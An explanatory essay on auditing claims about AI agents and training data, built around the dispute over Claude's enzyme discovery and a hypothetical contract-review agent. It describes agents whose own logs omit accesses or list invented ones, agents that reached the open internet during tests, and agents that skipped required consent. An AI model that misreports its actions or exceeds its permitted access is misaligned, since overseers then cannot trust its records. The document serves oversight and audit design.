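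*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, says that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist from the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the press coverage, adds that the team first came across the enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons", and regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts.

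Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre told CNN it was more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

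The match between the two findings is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Suppose a search would find the pattern half the time without help from the chats, and every time if the model had learned from them. The match would then only double the odds that the chats played a part, raising an initial probability of 10% to about 18%.

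### What evidence could settle it

The chats could have influenced the result in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| What may have happened | Evidence to examine | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned from the chats in training | The training data, searched for the team's text | Whether Anthropic used summaries or other data derived from the chats |
| An agent retrieved the chats during the search | The full logs of the agents' sessions | What the model had already learned |
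| Someone at Anthropic read the chats and steered the search | Access records for the stored chats, and every prompt | What people said to each other unrecorded |
| Claude found the pattern without the chats | A repeat of the search by a model that cannot have learned from them | Whether the original search went the same way |

The session logs would be the easiest to examine. Anthropic's technical report lists 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, which a language model could read for about $2,200 at the $10 per million tokens used in the contract example. The logs and prompts would also be relevant to Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a second phase, after the search, in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and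 ran the code.

An examiner could test what the model had learned by taking the exact version that ran the search, cutting it off from the internet, and asking it about details that only the Copenhagen team knew. It would be strong evidence of a leak if the model produced the nickname "jumbotrons" for these enzymes. Failure to produce any such details would be only weak evidence against a leak, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Newer models are useless for this test because the nickname is now in the newspapers.

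Searching the training data for the team's sentences would not find information derived from them. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises an article in Science, points out that a ban on training with user data does not necessarily rule out other kinds of processing. A company that analysed many conversations together could learn which problems scientists were close to solving, without copying anyone's manuscript.

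Providers can search their own records on a very large scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents costs more than $500,000 a day. But an outsider who reads the result of such a search still has to trust that the records were complete.

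### A record that the agent does not write

Financial auditors have long tested for missing entries. They check that the recorded events happened (occurrence) separately from whether every event was recorded (completeness). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this distinction to agents. Before anyone opens a record, the parties have to agree on which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records will decide it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will reach a verdict.

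The auditor can then judge a claim that the agent followed a policy to be contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven breach contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. If the auditor has neither, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The paper proves that the agent's own log can never support such a claim by itself. In the contract example, the proof works like this:

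1. Imagine one world in which the agent opened only the 50 contracts, and another in which it also opened a customer record and left that out of its log.
2. The log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable".

Signatures and hash chains do not help if an access was never logged, because there is no entry for them to protect. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

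The remedy is to compare the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor its operators can write to. In the contract review, that record is the access log of the firm's own drive. For outside services, signed receipts could serve the same purpose. The firm first has to replace the claim "the agent stayed out of the customer records" with a more exact one, such as "between 2 and 4 p.m. on 3 March, the credential issued for this review opened no file outside the contracts folder". It then checks each log against the other. Entries only in the drive's log are accesses missing from the agent's log, and entries only in the agent's log may be invented.

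| Agent's log | Drive's log | Verdict on the customer records |
|---|---|---|
| 50 contracts | The same 50 contracts | Supported, if the credential had no way around the drive's log |
| 50 contracts | 50 contracts and a customer record, under the review's own credential | Contradicted |
| 50 contracts | 50 contracts and a customer record, under an account that employees share | Undecidable, because an employee may have opened the record |
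| 50 contracts | 12 contracts | Supported on the same condition, but the agent's log lists 38 readings that apparently never happened |
| 50 contracts | Nothing between 3 and 4 p.m., after a storage failure | Undecidable |

The third row follows an example in the paper. A mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The log passes every signature check, but Zhao and colleagues don't blame the agent for the fourth email because someone else could have used the account. Giving each run its own credential would avoid this ambiguity.

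The evidence also supports a narrower claim than the firm might like, because the drive's log may not cover a backup, a copy on an employee's laptop, or a search index that shows snippets of customer records. The firm can close or log some of these routes, but it can't log what the model learned before the review began.

Usually, only the people who assemble training data record what goes into it, so an outsider can't support a claim that they left something out. Anthropic could have another party record each batch as it enters training, but that record would help only with later disputes.

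The period a claim covers also matters, as a similar dispute at OpenAI shows. After OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether private work done with Codex, the company's coding agent, had played a role. OpenAI said it had not accessed data from Buckmaster or Buckmaster's collaborator, but could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Days later, a spokesperson said "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted this and asked about all the earlier work. OpenAI's two statements are consistent,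 because the later denial covers only two months.

### When the agent could not see the rule

An agent can also use forbidden data because it cannot tell that they are forbidden. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One contains guidance on pay that the personnel department had put there temporarily. Only that department and managers may see it. Nothing the agent can see indicates this restriction, so it shares all three files.

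Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe ones, then reviewed all 600 runs by hand. Each model broke a policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and made errors in 2 to 8 of the safe ones. The researchers had removed every sign of the rules from the files and the tools' replies, so the high rate does not measure disobedience. It also does not show how often agents in real offices lack this information. In the patient-advocacy tests, by contrast, agents often skipped consent after opening a guide that explained it.

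If the agent never received the rule, the deployer should label the file, move it or block access. If the agent received the rule and ignored it, the provider should fix the model. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking what text the agent had received before it acted, then repeating the task with the rule stated clearly in that text.

Comparing access logs would miss some of these violations. In another case, an agent reads a document meant for a business partner and then a confidential quarterly report, and the user asks it to email the partner a summary of both. The agent is allowed to read both files, so its log would match the file server's, and neither would show a forbidden access. The violation occurs when the agent emails the confidential figures to the partner.

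Wu and Gong built a checker, Sentinel, that has the information the agent lacks. It keeps a map of the company's people, documents and groups, applies each proposed action to a copy of the map, and allows the action only if the result satisfies seven rules. Its decisions agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 69% for a filter that examined only the content. The map in this test held the relevant facts for every case, so agreement would probably be lower at a company whose file labels are incomplete or outdated.

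### Clean rooms, barriers and decoys

Software companies can use clean-room development to show that they did not copy a rival's code. One group studies the original program and describes in writing what it does. A second group, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. IBM's competitors used this method in the 1980s to make compatible computers. If a court later finds similar passages in the two programs, the company can show exactly what the second group received.

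The method depends on the second group's ignorance, which is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the public internet. The method could still help with the enzyme. An outside laboratory could give the original prompt and the same public databases to a Claude model whose training data Anthropic had fixed before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. If that model found the same repeats, the chats were not necessary for the discovery, though they might still have influenced the original search. If it found nothing, the older model might just have been less capable.

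Banks face a similar problem because they advise companies on secret mergers and also trade shares. They block traders from opening the advisers' files, record who receives confidential information, and review trades in those companies. These information barriers make misuse harder and leave records to investigate, but they can't show that an adviser and a trader never talked about a merger. A well-timed trade may also come from good research, just as Anthropic's search may have succeeded without the chats.

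Anthropic describes such a barrier when it says that its biologists cannot read user transcripts. But a model trained on the transcripts could carry information to the laboratory without any employee reading them, so the barrier has to cover training too. According to Anthropic's announcement, a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. This is not evidence of a breach, but an examiner would need to check the team's training data as well as its access to the transcripts.

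Some leaks bypass the model, so an honest statement about training data would not cover them. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

Decoys can reveal leaks along routes that nobody thought to log. From July to November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore and colleagues put about two million fake secrets, such as passwords and keys to empty accounts, into prompts to AI services. Each secret went to only one provider, once, so any attempt to use it showed which provider's customers were exposed. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that the study, published by the security firm Dragos, found evidence of breaches at three providers that had not known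 about them. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that strangers had visited the planted web addresses and used the planted keys.

The firm in the contract example could add decoy records of invented customers, each with an email address that appears nowhere else, and set the drive to raise an alarm when anyone opens one. If 20 of 10,000 records are decoys, an agent that copies the whole folder will trip the alarm. But an agent that opens ten records at random has only a 2% chance of opening a decoy, and an agent that looks up a particular supplier will never open one. If no email arrives at the invented addresses, that also proves little about training, because a company can train on a decoy without writing to its address.

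Scientists would find decoys harder to use. The Copenhagen team could have put a false DNA sequence in its drafts, but agents searching real databases would not have found it. The sequence would probably not have appeared in the result, even if the drafts had inspired the search.

### The privacy cost of complete records

Even a log that leaves out the contents of files can reveal a lot about people. A hospital's log of who opened which file might show that a patient had seen a psychiatrist. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record hold only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. In the contract review, the firm could delete the drive's log once the dispute period has ended.

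Claims about training are harder to verify while protecting privacy, because the evidence may be the private conversations themselves. A provider that promptly deletes chats protects its customers' privacy, but then has no copies to search for in its training data. The customers could keep their own dated copies, as Research POP suggests for scientists who may need to show when they had an idea. An independent examiner could then search the training data for that text without the provider having to keep the chats. But the scientists would have to show their unpublished work to another outsider.
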